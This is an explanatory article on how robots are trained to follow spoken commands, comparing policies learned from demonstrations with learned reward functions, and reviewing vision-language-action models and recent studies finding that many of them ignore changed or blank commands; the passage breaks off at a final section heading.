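# Teaching robots to follow commands: learning actions or learning reward functions

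## What does it mean to ground a command in actions or in a reward?

In robotics, grounding means connecting words to things a robot can perceive, do or aim for. To follow the command "pick up the cup", a robot has to match the word "cup" to a pattern in its camera image, then move its gripper to grasp and lift the cup. Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) use this command in *Robots That Use Language* to show how much a speaker leaves out. If the cup has water in it, the robot should avoid spilling it, even though the speaker didn't mention water.

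Engineers have two main ways to train a robot to follow commands. They can train it on examples to turn a command and its observations directly into actions. Or they can train it to turn the command into a reward function, which scores how well it is doing what the speaker asked, and then have it find actions that score well. "Action grounding" and "reward grounding" are descriptive labels for these two families of methods, not established terms.

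### States, actions and rewards

Both families usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of decisions that follow one another and whose outcomes may be uncertain. One example can carry all the definitions. Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, consider a robot in a house that receives the command "go to the fruit bowl", and they built simulated houses to test commands of this kind. The MDP has five parts:

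- The states, S, are the situations the robot can be in. In the simulated houses a state is a square on a floor grid plus the direction the robot faces.
- The actions, A, are the things it can do: step forward one square, turn left or turn right. (A fourth action picks up and drops objects, which this command does not require.)
- The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A step across open floor moves the robot one square, and a step into a wall does not.
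- The reward, R(s, a), is a number that says how good it is to take action a in state s. The simulated houses gave 10 for completing the task.
- The discount, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the robot has to wait for it. Fu and colleagues set it at 0.99.

"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Position and direction are enough for "go to the fruit bowl", but for "move the fruit bowl to the bathroom", the state must also include whether the robot is holding the bowl.

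The robot's aim is to maximise its return, the discounted sum of the rewards it collects:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the only reward is the 10 at the fruit bowl. A route that gets there on the twelfth action has a return of 10 × 0.99¹¹, or about 8.95, while a route of twenty actions has a return of about 8.26. The reward function contains nothing about routes, but the discount gives the shorter one a higher return. This effect is easy to overlook. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, has an exercise in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, adds up the rewards without a discount, and finds that the robot does not get any better at escaping. A robot that wanders for an hour before escaping earns the same +1 as one that walks straight out, so the total reward does not favour speed.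 The chapter also describes a common alternative, a reward of −1 for every step before the escape.

A policy is a rule for acting, written as a function π(a | s) that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A real robot rarely has direct access to the state, so it works from an observation o, such as a camera image. The command ℓ can be treated as another part of the observation, one that stays fixed for the whole attempt, as Fu, Korattikara and colleagues explain on their project page. A policy that takes commands then has the form π(a | o, ℓ), and the corresponding reward function has the form r(o, a, ℓ). Much of the difference between the two approaches is in which of these functions the engineers train.

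The usual training material is the demonstration, a recording of each state and the action taken in it, from the start of the task to the end. A planning program or a person steering the robot can produce one.

There are two ways to get a policy from a reward function, depending on whether the robot has a model of the dynamics (a map of the house and the effect of each action). If it does, it can plan, which means computing a good policy before it moves. One planning method works backwards from the goal. The action that reaches the bowl is worth 10, so being two actions away is worth 9.9, being three away is worth about 9.8, and so on until every state in the house has a value. The robot then always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value. If the robot has no model of the dynamics, it has to learn by acting. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the family of methods for this case.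 The robot tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and adjusts its policy towards the actions that led to more reward.

### One command in two houses

The same command can require different actions in different houses. In one house, the fruit bowl is four squares straight ahead, so the robot must take four steps forward. In another, there is a wall in front of the robot and the bowl is in a room off to the left, so it must turn left, take three steps, turn right and take two more. The project page shows the same problem with two mazes and the command "go to the green star". A policy copied from one maze to the other runs into a wall.

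The reward function, by contrast, can stay the same. Fu and colleagues suggest that a fruit-bowl detector running on the robot's camera view would be enough. It gives a high score at the bowl and a low score elsewhere, whatever the floor plan.

A trained policy can do more than repeat a fixed list of moves, because it takes the camera image as input. After training in enough houses, it might turn away from walls and head for doorways that look as though they lead to kitchens. Fu and colleagues object that such a policy has to both interpret the command and navigate the building, and the robot fails if either ability doesn't carry over to a new house. A reward function only has to capture what the command means.

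That problem is not trivial either. The detector has to recognise fruit bowls that were not in its training data, and it has to score the right thing. A detector that responds whenever a bowl is in view would reward the robot for looking at it from across the room. Sutton and Barto's chapter gives a similar example from chess, in which a program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.

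Even a perfect detector doesn't give the robot a route from its starting square to the bowl, because it only scores arrival. If the robot has a map, it can plan a route. Otherwise it has to explore, and when the only reward is at the bowl, it gets no useful feedback until it happens to arrive there.

A robot given a reward model still has to find actions that earn the reward, and a 2019 experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how hard this can be. They trained a reward model directly on the correct reward values, which would not be available in practice, to minimize errors in interpreting the command. With this model, an exact planner that knew the dynamics completed 86.1% of the training tasks, while DQN, a standard RL algorithm that had to learn by trial and error, completed 7.5%. The researchers attributed DQN's low score to exploration, since a robot moving at random in these houses almost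 never reaches the reward. Adding hints calculated from the true dynamics raised DQN's completion rate to 54.7%, but a robot in an unmapped house would not have these hints.

The difficulty has persisted beyond those algorithms. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey much recent work on rewards that rise as a task advances. They too motivate this work by noting that a robot learns very little from a signal it receives only on success, especially in long tasks.

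### The two approaches side by side

| | Action grounding | Reward grounding |
|---|---|---|
| What training produces | A policy, π(a \| o, ℓ) | A reward function, r(o, a, ℓ) |
| What happens when a command arrives | The policy outputs an action, observes the result, and outputs the next | A planner or RL looks for actions that earn a high return |
| What must carry over to a new house | Both the meaning of the command and the skill of getting there | The meaning of the command |
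| What remains to be done in a new house | Nothing, if the policy generalises | Finding the route |

Both approaches produce a robot that acts on a policy, and both may use a reward. Some researchers train a policy by reinforcement learning, using hand-written detectors that reward the robot when it completes a training task, then discard the detectors and keep the policy. This still counts as action grounding, because the trained policy maps the command directly to actions. In reward grounding, the robot keeps the reward function and uses it to work out how to act in places it has not seen.

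Other papers divide the field differently. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by the role of language in the system. Its categories include language for evaluating states, which covers reward design, and language as a condition on the policy. Vision-language-action models (large pretrained image-and-text models further trained to output robot actions) form a separate category. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the distinction between rewards and actions by separating goal-based from action-based representations. For example, "Avoid the red room" can become a logical formula meaning "not in the red room", or a list of moves such as north, north, west, west, north, north. The formula applies in any building with a red room, unlike the list, which fits only one floor plan. The goal-based category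 is broader than reward functions, however, because it also includes logical formulas that a planner can use without a numerical score.

Reward grounding does not depend on any one training method. The classic method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the reward function that best explains a set of demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues describe rewards that instead come from a pretrained model's score for how well an image matches the command, from comparisons between better and worse attempts, and from code that a language model writes.

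### The original case for each

The argument for rewards starts from the observation that a command such as "go to the fruit bowl" names a goal and leaves the means open. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, complained that existing systems translated commands into sequences of robot actions, and that such a sequence often suits one situation only. They trained their system to translate commands into reward functions instead, and reported that what it learned carried over to new environments and even to a robot with a different set of actions. A robot on legs and a robot on wheels need different motor commands to reach the same bowl, but they can share a definition of having reached it. (This works only if the reward depends on where the robot ends up. A reward that also depends on the particular action, as the general form R(s,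 a) allows, would need translating for the second robot.)

The idea is older than its use with language. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same reason for preferring a reward to a policy, and points out that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is enough for the difference to matter. If the floor becomes slippery, a route along the top of the stairs may no longer be a sensible way to the kitchen, but the old reward function still correctly describes the goal of reaching the fruit bowl.

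Fu and colleagues argued that if a command's role is to communicate a goal, then understanding the command and planning how to carry it out are separate problems, and engineers should train the robot to solve them separately. The argument is strong for commands that name goals, but people also give commands that name movements, and *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* treats these as a category that reward functions cannot directly represent.

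The case for actions is more practical. A trained policy takes in the image and the command and produces a movement, with no need for a map, a planner or further trial and error. Fu and colleagues concede that a policy may be the better choice where the robot cannot run RL in a new place, "such as for time or safety reasons". Someone who asks a household robot for the fruit bowl will not want to wait while it makes several thousand attempts, and it may drop the bowl during some of them. Tellex and colleagues noted in 2020 that RL for following instructions was hard to run on a physical robot because it required so many attempts.

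Demonstrations also contain information that a reward function leaves out. A recording of a person driving the robot to the kitchen includes the route, the turns and the speed, and a policy can learn these without anyone having to define success in numbers. But the training data then has to show how to reach the goal as well as what the goal is. The policy has to learn enough from the houses in its demonstrations to navigate one it has never entered.

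## How does a robot learn to go straight from a command to actions?

Before large pretrained models, a robot that followed commands often had a map that named every object, and the hard part was connecting the words of a command to the map. A group at MIT worked on this around 2010. Its first system read directions as a flat sequence of steps, each with a verb, a spatial word such as "past" and a landmark. *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, 2011) reports that the system followed 67% of 150 sets of directions through an office, compared with 85% for people. But given "Go to the door across from the elevators", it could not tell whether to approach the door or the elevators.

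### Splitting the command into clauses

The group's next system, Generalized Grounding Graphs, used the command's grammar to solve this problem. *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, 2011) describes a version for a robotic forklift.

A parser turns "Put the tire pallet on the truck" into a small tree of clauses. The top clause is an event, "put", with two arguments: an object, "the tire pallet", and a place, "on the truck". The place contains another object, "the truck". A fourth type of clause, the path, covers phrases like "past the truck". The robot then has to match each clause in the tree to something real: one of the pallets on its map, one of the trucks, a spot on the truck bed, and a motion that takes the pallet there.

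For each clause, a trained model gives the probability that a candidate is the right match:

p(φ = true | clause, γ) ∝ exp(Σₖ μₖsₖ)

Here γ stands for the candidate objects, places or motions, φ is true if they match the clause, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Each sₖ is a feature with the value 1 or 0, such as "the truck supports the pallet, and the clause contains the word 'on'". Each μₖ is a weight that the model learns from examples. Combining geometric tests with words produced 147,274 features. The probability for a whole plan is the product of the probabilities for its clauses. The weights for "on" do not depend on the noun that follows, so the system can learn the word from examples with trucks and apply it to trailers.

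There are too many combinations of objects, places and motions to score them all, so the system uses a beam search, which keeps only the twenty best candidates for each clause. It searches for objects and places first, then for sequences of actions that involve them, and outputs the plan with the highest probability.

This is action grounding because the system learned which recorded motions go with which words, and it outputs a sequence of actions in response to a command. It slightly resembles reward grounding because it searches for the best-scoring plan.

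To get training data, Tellex and colleagues showed people videos of a simulated forklift and asked them to type a command that would make an expert driver do the same thing. Forty-five people wrote just under 300 commands for 22 videos, about 13 per video. The videos had no captions, so the wording varied widely, and some commands made no sense ("Load the forklift onto the trailer").

The researchers then split the commands into clauses by hand and labelled each object and place clause with the thing it referred to. For event and path clauses, they simply used the whole recorded motion as the label. This was inaccurate for commands such as "pick up the tires and place them by the trailer", where each verb covers only half of the recording. The model also needed examples of wrong matches, so the researchers paired clauses with random objects. They then had to relabel some of these pairs as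 correct, because a phrase like "the pallet" fits any pallet.

The trained model judged 86% of matches correctly when given hand-parsed clauses, with 91% for objects and 70% for places. Following a whole command was harder. In that test, the system made a plan, a simulator carried it out, and five people rated each video on whether the forklift was following the command.

| What people watched | Share they accepted |
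|---|---|
| The original video for the command | 91% |
| A random video | 11% |
| A plan chosen with random scores | 28% |
| A plan chosen with learned scores, hand-parsed, all test commands | 47% |
| The same, for the 30 commands with the most confident plans | 63% |
| Learned scores with automatic parsing, 30 most confident | 54% |

The 28% is the right baseline because the search only considers plans that a forklift could sensibly carry out, and some of these are correct by luck. Learned scores clearly beat it. It is less certain how much automatic parsing hurts performance, because with 30 commands the figures of 63% and 54% each have a margin of eight points either way. The system's confidence was a useful sign of whether it was right, and Tellex and colleagues suggest that a robot could use it to decide when to ask before acting.

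The system was limited mainly by its training data. One person called a pallet that stood apart from the others "the lonely pallet", and the system could not interpret the phrase because "lonely" was not in the training set. The meanings it learned for common words also depended on where the examples came from. From the office directions, it learned a version of "to" that overshoots the landmark, probably because people wrote things like "walk to the end of the hall and turn left". More examples would have helped, but somebody had to link every phrase in them to an object, place or motion.

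### Copying the demonstrator

Behavioural cloning needs no parser and no labels for individual phrases. Its training data consists of demonstrations paired with whole commands. Training looks for the policy that makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible:

maximise over θ: Σᵢ Σₜ log π_θ(aᵢₜ | oᵢₜ, ℓᵢ)

The index i runs over the demonstrations, and t runs over the time steps in each one. Demonstration i has the command ℓᵢ, and at step t the robot had the observation oᵢₜ and the demonstrator took the action aᵢₜ. The policy π_θ has adjustable numbers θ, usually the weights of a neural network. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with.

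Suppose the command is "go to the fruit bowl" and the demonstrator turned left at a doorway. A policy that gives "turn left" a probability of 0.9 there adds log 0.9, or about −0.11, to the sum, while one that gives it 0.1 adds about −2.3. Training changes θ to bring these terms closer to zero. The sum has no term for arriving at the bowl, so a policy can agree with the demonstrator at almost every step, get one turn wrong, and end up in the wrong room with a good training score.

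### Why small errors add up

If a policy chooses the right action 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. Many current robots take 50 actions a second, so 100 steps take only two seconds.

This calculation is too pessimistic about individual slips, most of which are harmless. A gripper that is a millimetre off can still close on the cup. But the calculation is too optimistic in treating errors as independent. After a slip, the robot may be somewhere the demonstrator never went, such as right up against a wall. The demonstrations contain no example of backing away from a wall, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the robot drifts further from its training data.

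Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a formal limit on the damage in 2010:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. π* is the demonstrator's policy, and π is the robot's copy of it. ε is the chance that the copy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. At each of the T steps, the robot has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case it never recovers and every later step goes wrong, which costs at most T. Each step therefore adds at most about εT to the expected cost, and adding this up over T steps gives εT².

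With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, the extra penalty is at most 10, equivalent to losing 10 of the 100 steps. With 200 steps the limit rises to 40, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the maximum penalty. If the robot could always recover at once, the maximum would only double. This bound describes the worst case, and the penalty can be much lower in tasks where mistakes are easy to correct.

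One common remedy is to predict a chunk of actions at a time. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence, which predicts 50 actions and executes 15 or 25 of them before it predicts again. For a one-minute task on a robot that takes 50 actions a second, this cuts the number of decisions from 3,000 to as few as 120. If each decision were 99% reliable, the chance of a minute without errors would rise from almost zero to about 30%. The real gain is smaller, since a whole chunk is harder to get right than a single action. Chunks also make the robot slower to react. A humanoid policy in *CLIFT* (2026) commits to 1.6 seconds of movement before it plans again, so it can respond late if somebody moves the object it is reaching for.

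Another remedy is to collect corrections. In DAgger, a method that Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the trained policy controls the robot, and an expert then labels the situations the robot got into with the actions it should have taken. The engineers add these examples to the training data, train the policy again and repeat the process. This gives the robot examples of how to get away from the wall. If a single mistake is easy to recover from, the possible damage grows in proportion to T instead of T². However, an expert has to be available throughout training. In a less demanding version, a person takes over the controls when the robot goes wrong. Ai and colleagues included recordings of such interventions in their training data.

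### Building a vision-language-action model

A policy trained from scratch on demonstrations has the same trouble with "the lonely pallet" as the forklift did, because it is trained only on the words in its demonstrations. A vision-language model (VLM) has already learned from a vast number of images and texts what the things most words refer to look like. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an attempt to keep that knowledge and add the ability to produce robot actions.

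π0.7 starts from Gemma 3, a VLM from Google with about 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The engineers extended its input to include images from up to four cameras, several earlier frames from each, the robot's joint positions, and the command. They added a network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", to produce the movements.

The training data consists mainly of demonstrations in which a person steers the robot, with a written description of the task. Ai and colleagues used demonstrations from many kinds of robot, in laboratories and homes, and added first-person videos of people doing chores and web material such as questions about pictures. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes how π0.5, an earlier model from the company, was trained on the same mixture of robot and web data to help it generalise. Some robot datasets are now very large,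 and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) used more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings.

RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, got a model built to produce words to produce movements by representing them as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. An action is a short list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper forwards and how far to turn it. Google's researchers divided the range of each number into 256 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The model could then predict an action the way it predicts the next words of a sentence, so the behavioural cloning objective became the normal training objective of a language model. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2's importance for robotics to that of GPT-3 for language models. OpenVLA, an open-source model released in 2024, also wrote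 its actions as tokens.

Generating tokens one at a time is slow. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per action, so a chunk of 50 actions would take 700 tokens at one token per number. Researchers have since found ways to compress these sequences, but many newer models output the numbers directly.

Doing this naively causes a different problem. Suppose half of the demonstrators walked the robot around the left side of a table and half around the right. A network that learns to predict a single movement with the smallest squared error will predict the average of the two, which leads straight into the table. Flow matching avoids this by teaching the network to turn random noise into a movement, step by step:

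1. Take a real chunk of actions, a, from a demonstration, and a random chunk of the same size, z.
2. Mix them into x = s·a + (1 − s)·z, where s is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Train the network to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the real actions, from x, s, the observation and the command.
4. When the robot is running, start from new noise and move a little in the predicted direction, several times over. π0.7 takes five such steps.

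Different noise can lead to different movements, so the robot may pass the table on the left in one attempt and on the right in another.

π0.7 uses both kinds of output. Its VLM learns by predicting compressed action tokens, which is the more stable way to train it, while the action expert learns by flow matching. The engineers also block the action expert's training signal from changing the VLM. Once trained, the simplest version needs 38 milliseconds on one GPU to produce a chunk. What comes out is a set of target positions for the joints or grippers, and a conventional controller moves the motors. On the humanoid in *CLIFT* the division of labour goes further. The VLA sets targets for the arms and hands and a walking speed, and a separate controller keeps the robot on its feet.

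Behavioural cloning copies bad demonstrations as faithfully as good ones, so engineers usually discard the bad ones. Ai and colleagues kept them and added labels for how well each attempt went, which plain behavioural cloning leaves out. During training, the prompt includes the attempt's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. They trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts, one with labels and one without for each of four sets of recordings: the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Adding the worse recordings could make the robot worse when the model was trained without labels, but with labels the robot kept improving.

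### Success rates on new homes, objects and tasks

The highest recent figures come from tasks that the engineers chose in advance. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot's whole body. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented its successor as the company's most capable VLA. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% above an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. These gains are relative, so a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 100%. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (智东西, 2026) gives some individual results. The success rate rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on the table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

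The same model helped a humanoid robot sort car parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line required, with a success rate of 96%. A second model kept track of the overall job while the VLA moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that the company did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would place ten in a row correctly about two times in three. This is also a narrow test of following commands, because the robot did one job in a place its developers had prepared for.

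Ai and colleagues ran a harder test in homes, using four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in π0.7's training data. They gave it 14 series of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. It followed many more of them than the company's two previous models. It was also better at following unusually worded instructions, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", though all the models could follow plain ones like "pick up the spoon".

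Finding the way through an unfamiliar building, the problem in the fruit-bowl example, remains difficult. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) tested an open model on written route directions in simulated buildings that were new to it. The model succeeded in 57.5% of runs on one standard set of directions, barely ahead of the best of the other open models, and in 59.6% on another, where its lead was clearer. On the first set, 69% of runs came close enough to the goal at some point, so in more than one run in ten the robot reached the right place but failed to stop there.

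*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested its model, VLAct, on a real robot arm, including on tasks with new objects. On short tasks from its training, VLAct succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, compared with 77.5% for a baseline without the paper's proposed extra pretraining. On longer tasks outside the training data, some with every object replaced by an unfamiliar one such as a toy chicken or a pepper, VLAct scored 82.5% and the baseline 47.5%. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but each task had only ten attempts. The long-task scores also include partial credit, so a robot that always completed two of three steps but never finished would score 67%.

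Success rates fall further on new tasks. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it trained on, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. Ai and colleagues warn that it is hard to be sure which tasks are new, because such a large training set may contain a related movement under another label. They also found that removing the most varied 20% of the robot data made the model clearly worse at new tasks, while removing a random 20% did much less harm.

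Other tests of such models are less encouraging. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on a benchmark with both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Its success rate on the unfamiliar tasks averaged 24% over five repeats of the test. Its results on the familiar tasks were also erratic. It took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a part onto a square peg. *Look Before Acting* (2026) found a similar spread when it trained several models on the same ten simulated tasks. OpenVLA averaged 40%, π0.5 65% and the best of the other existing models 74%. π0.5 closed the fridge in every attempt but put a phone on its base in only 5% of them. A model's average across tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether it can do a particular task.

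Robots still can't do long new tasks from a single command. Ai and colleagues write that just telling π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which has many stages and can take five minutes, would not work. The robot could do it when a person talked it through the task with instructions like "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on those spoken instructions to take over from the person, and the robot did about as well. A person still had to work out the steps for the new task, but didn't have to steer the robot through them.

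In the most surprising result, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of industrial arms much larger and heavier than the ones the company had used to collect its laundry demonstrations. The model had recordings of the larger arms doing other tasks, but none of them folding laundry. With the help of generated images of what the next stage should look like, it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who had never folded a shirt with these arms made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The demonstrators had tilted the gripper to pick up the cloth, but the model brought the larger arms straight down, which suited them better. This suggests that robots with different bodies can share learned skills as well as rewards.

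Most businesses will still want to train a model on their own task first. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service for this. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, and the company uses them to adapt its latest model.

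## Do robots trained on actions attend to the words?

A robot can pass a test of following commands without using the commands. If a scene nearly always comes with the same task, the camera image is enough to predict the right actions, so training does little to make the policy use the words. Since 2025, researchers have checked for this by keeping the scene the same and changing, blanking or scrambling the command. Many of the policies they tested still did the usual task.

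### Why training lets a policy ignore the command

Suppose a training set contains 100 demonstrations that start from the same scene, a table with a cup and a spoon. In 95 of them the command is "pick up the cup", and in 5 it is "pick up the spoon". The best a policy can do without language is to give the cup a probability of 0.95 and the spoon 0.05. Behavioural cloning maximises the log probability of the demonstrator's choices, so this policy's average loss per demonstration is

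−(0.95 log 0.95 + 0.05 log 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A policy that uses the command perfectly has a loss of zero on this choice, so reading the command can lower the loss by at most 0.20. Nearly all of that reduction comes in the first few steps, because once the arm is moving towards the cup, the image shows where it is going. Averaged over 100 steps, the reduction is 0.002 per step, and a policy might lower its loss as much by copying the movements slightly more exactly.

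A robot that always reaches for the cup succeeds on 95% of the training commands, barely worse than one that reads the command. But it fails every time the command is "pick up the spoon". More balanced data would make this failure show up sooner. Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap* that when k tasks share a scene and each comes up equally often, a policy that ignores language can succeed at most 1/k of the time.

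*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional mutual information, I(a; ℓ | o), to describe the problem. It measures how much the command ℓ reduces uncertainty about the action a once the robot has the observation o. In the cup example, it is the same 0.20. When it is close to zero, a policy can learn to ignore the command and still fit the training data.

In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculated a similar figure for whole datasets. Their "scene entropy" is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the task when the starting scene is known. The cup scene has 0.29 bits. LIBERO, the simulated benchmark behind most of the tests below, has 0.88. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO's four main suites of ten tasks each: Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, Goal varies only the goal, and Long combines all three in longer tasks.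 Ten equally common tasks in one scene have a scene entropy of 3.32 bits, so the Goal suite alone contributes 0.83 bits to the four-suite average of 0.88. In the other three suites, the task can almost always be identified from the scene.

LIBERO's standard test does little to reveal whether a robot attends to the words, because its test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted very slightly, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *LIBERO-PRO*.

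### Blank and scrambled commands

The simplest check is to delete the command. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with three VLAs that had been among the strongest on LIBERO: π0 and π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA.

| Model | With commands, all suites | No command, all suites | No command, Object | No command, Goal |
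|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 56.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 26.8% | 3.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT did as well on the Object suite without commands as with them. On the Goal suite, which has ten tasks, it and π0.5 succeeded about one time in ten without commands, as a policy would if it always did the same task.

Meaningless commands give similar results. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made almost the same movements. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changed every command to a generic one such as "do something", and π0 still completed 26% of the original tasks. The study's steering method raised this to 62.5%, which is a doubtful improvement because the robot was more reliably doing a task the command didn't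 specify.

*LangForce* (2026) removed language from training too. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, a model trained only on images succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for one trained with commands.

A robot that starts work without a valid command could also be a hazard. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) proposes a gate that compares the policy's predictions with and without the command and lets the robot start only if they differ enough.

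Still, giving a robot a blank command is a weak test of whether its policy uses real commands, because a person who got no instructions might also guess the usual task. A better test is to give the robot a clear command for a different task.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for LIBERO's scenes, all physically possible and none of them paraphrases. Fang and colleagues wrote 50, some with objects that were not in LIBERO's training data. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked for a different visible, reachable object in the Object suite's scenes. They tested π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and two "world-action models", FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict video as well as actions.

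| Test | Model | Success, original commands | Success, changed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and Zhao | π0.5 | 93.8% | 21.4% |
| Fang and colleagues | π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% |
| | π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% |
| | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues | π0.5 | 98.2% | 11.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| | FastWAM | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | LingBot-VA | 99.6% | 1.3% |

The robots usually did the scene's original task instead. In Fang and colleagues' test, OpenVLA-OFT did so in 78.6% of attempts and π0.5 in 60.9%. Jiang and colleagues found the same on real robots in six scenes, where π0.5 picked up the requested object 5.8% of the time and the usual one 74.2% of the time. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

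The usual object seems to distract the models. When Fang and colleagues removed it from one set of scenes but kept the changed commands, average success across their three models rose from 20% to 40%.

Success also depends on which part of the command changes. In Hou and Zhao's test, π0.5 succeeded in 29.3% of attempts when the command named a different object, but in none of 260 attempts when it named a different destination, such as the stove instead of the plate.

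### Not reading, misreading and lacking the skill

A robot that fails to pick up the spoon may have ignored the command, misunderstood it, or understood it but been unable to grasp the spoon. Researchers can tell these failures apart with other measurements, but not from the overall success rate alone.

| Failure | What the robot does | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reading the command | The same thing whatever the command | Change the command and keep the scene fixed |
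| Misreading it | Something different for each command, but the wrong thing | Record which object or place it goes to |
| Lacking the skill | Goes for the right object but cannot finish | Score the choice of object and the movement separately |

*MESA* (2026) has a simple measure for the last of these. If S is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the requested task, and D is the share in which it completes a different one, the language following rate is

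L = S / (S + D)

Suppose two robots each succeed in 30% of attempts. One does the wrong task in another 50%, so its L is 37.5%. The other does the wrong task in only 5% and completes no task in the rest, so its L is 86%. The first mainly needs to use language better, while the second mainly needs better motor skills. L doesn't show whether the first robot ignored its commands or misread them. Distinguishing the two requires comparing its behavior when the commands are blank or wrong.

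*Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) made such a comparison after adding Greek to an existing policy. In 82% of failures with Greek commands, the robot completed a different task in the scene. With deliberately wrong commands, the figure was 79%. The robot was clearly capable of carrying out tasks, so most of the failures were in understanding the commands. Yet all six versions of the policy scored higher than they would have by ignoring the command, even on Greek from an independent translator, so they had learned some of the language.

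Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed, to tell whether each model had ignored the command or misread it. When the command named a new object, three of them, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the same place as before, so they had ignored the change. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went wrongly to the spot where the named object had stood in its own training scene. These models had learned to connect an object's name, such as "butter", with a location.

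The command can influence π0.5's actions by two routes. It can affect how the model processes the image, which helps locate the named object, or it can affect the actions directly. The researchers then moved the target object and blocked one route at a time. Out of 200 attempts, the unmodified robot reached for the object in its new position 29 times. It did so 64 times with the direct route blocked and never with the image route blocked. Blocking the direct route made almost no difference in the original scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. So π0.5 can often find the object, but a remembered location overrides what it finds.

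Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of the command. The classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly, even though the robot rarely went for that object. This is limited evidence of understanding, because the classifier might only have detected the object's name in the command.

They also show an example in which π0.5's attention stays on the tomato sauce after the command changes to BBQ sauce. That may not be typical, because Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 was bad at locating BBQ sauce by name but much better with soup and butter.

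### Evidence that the words matter

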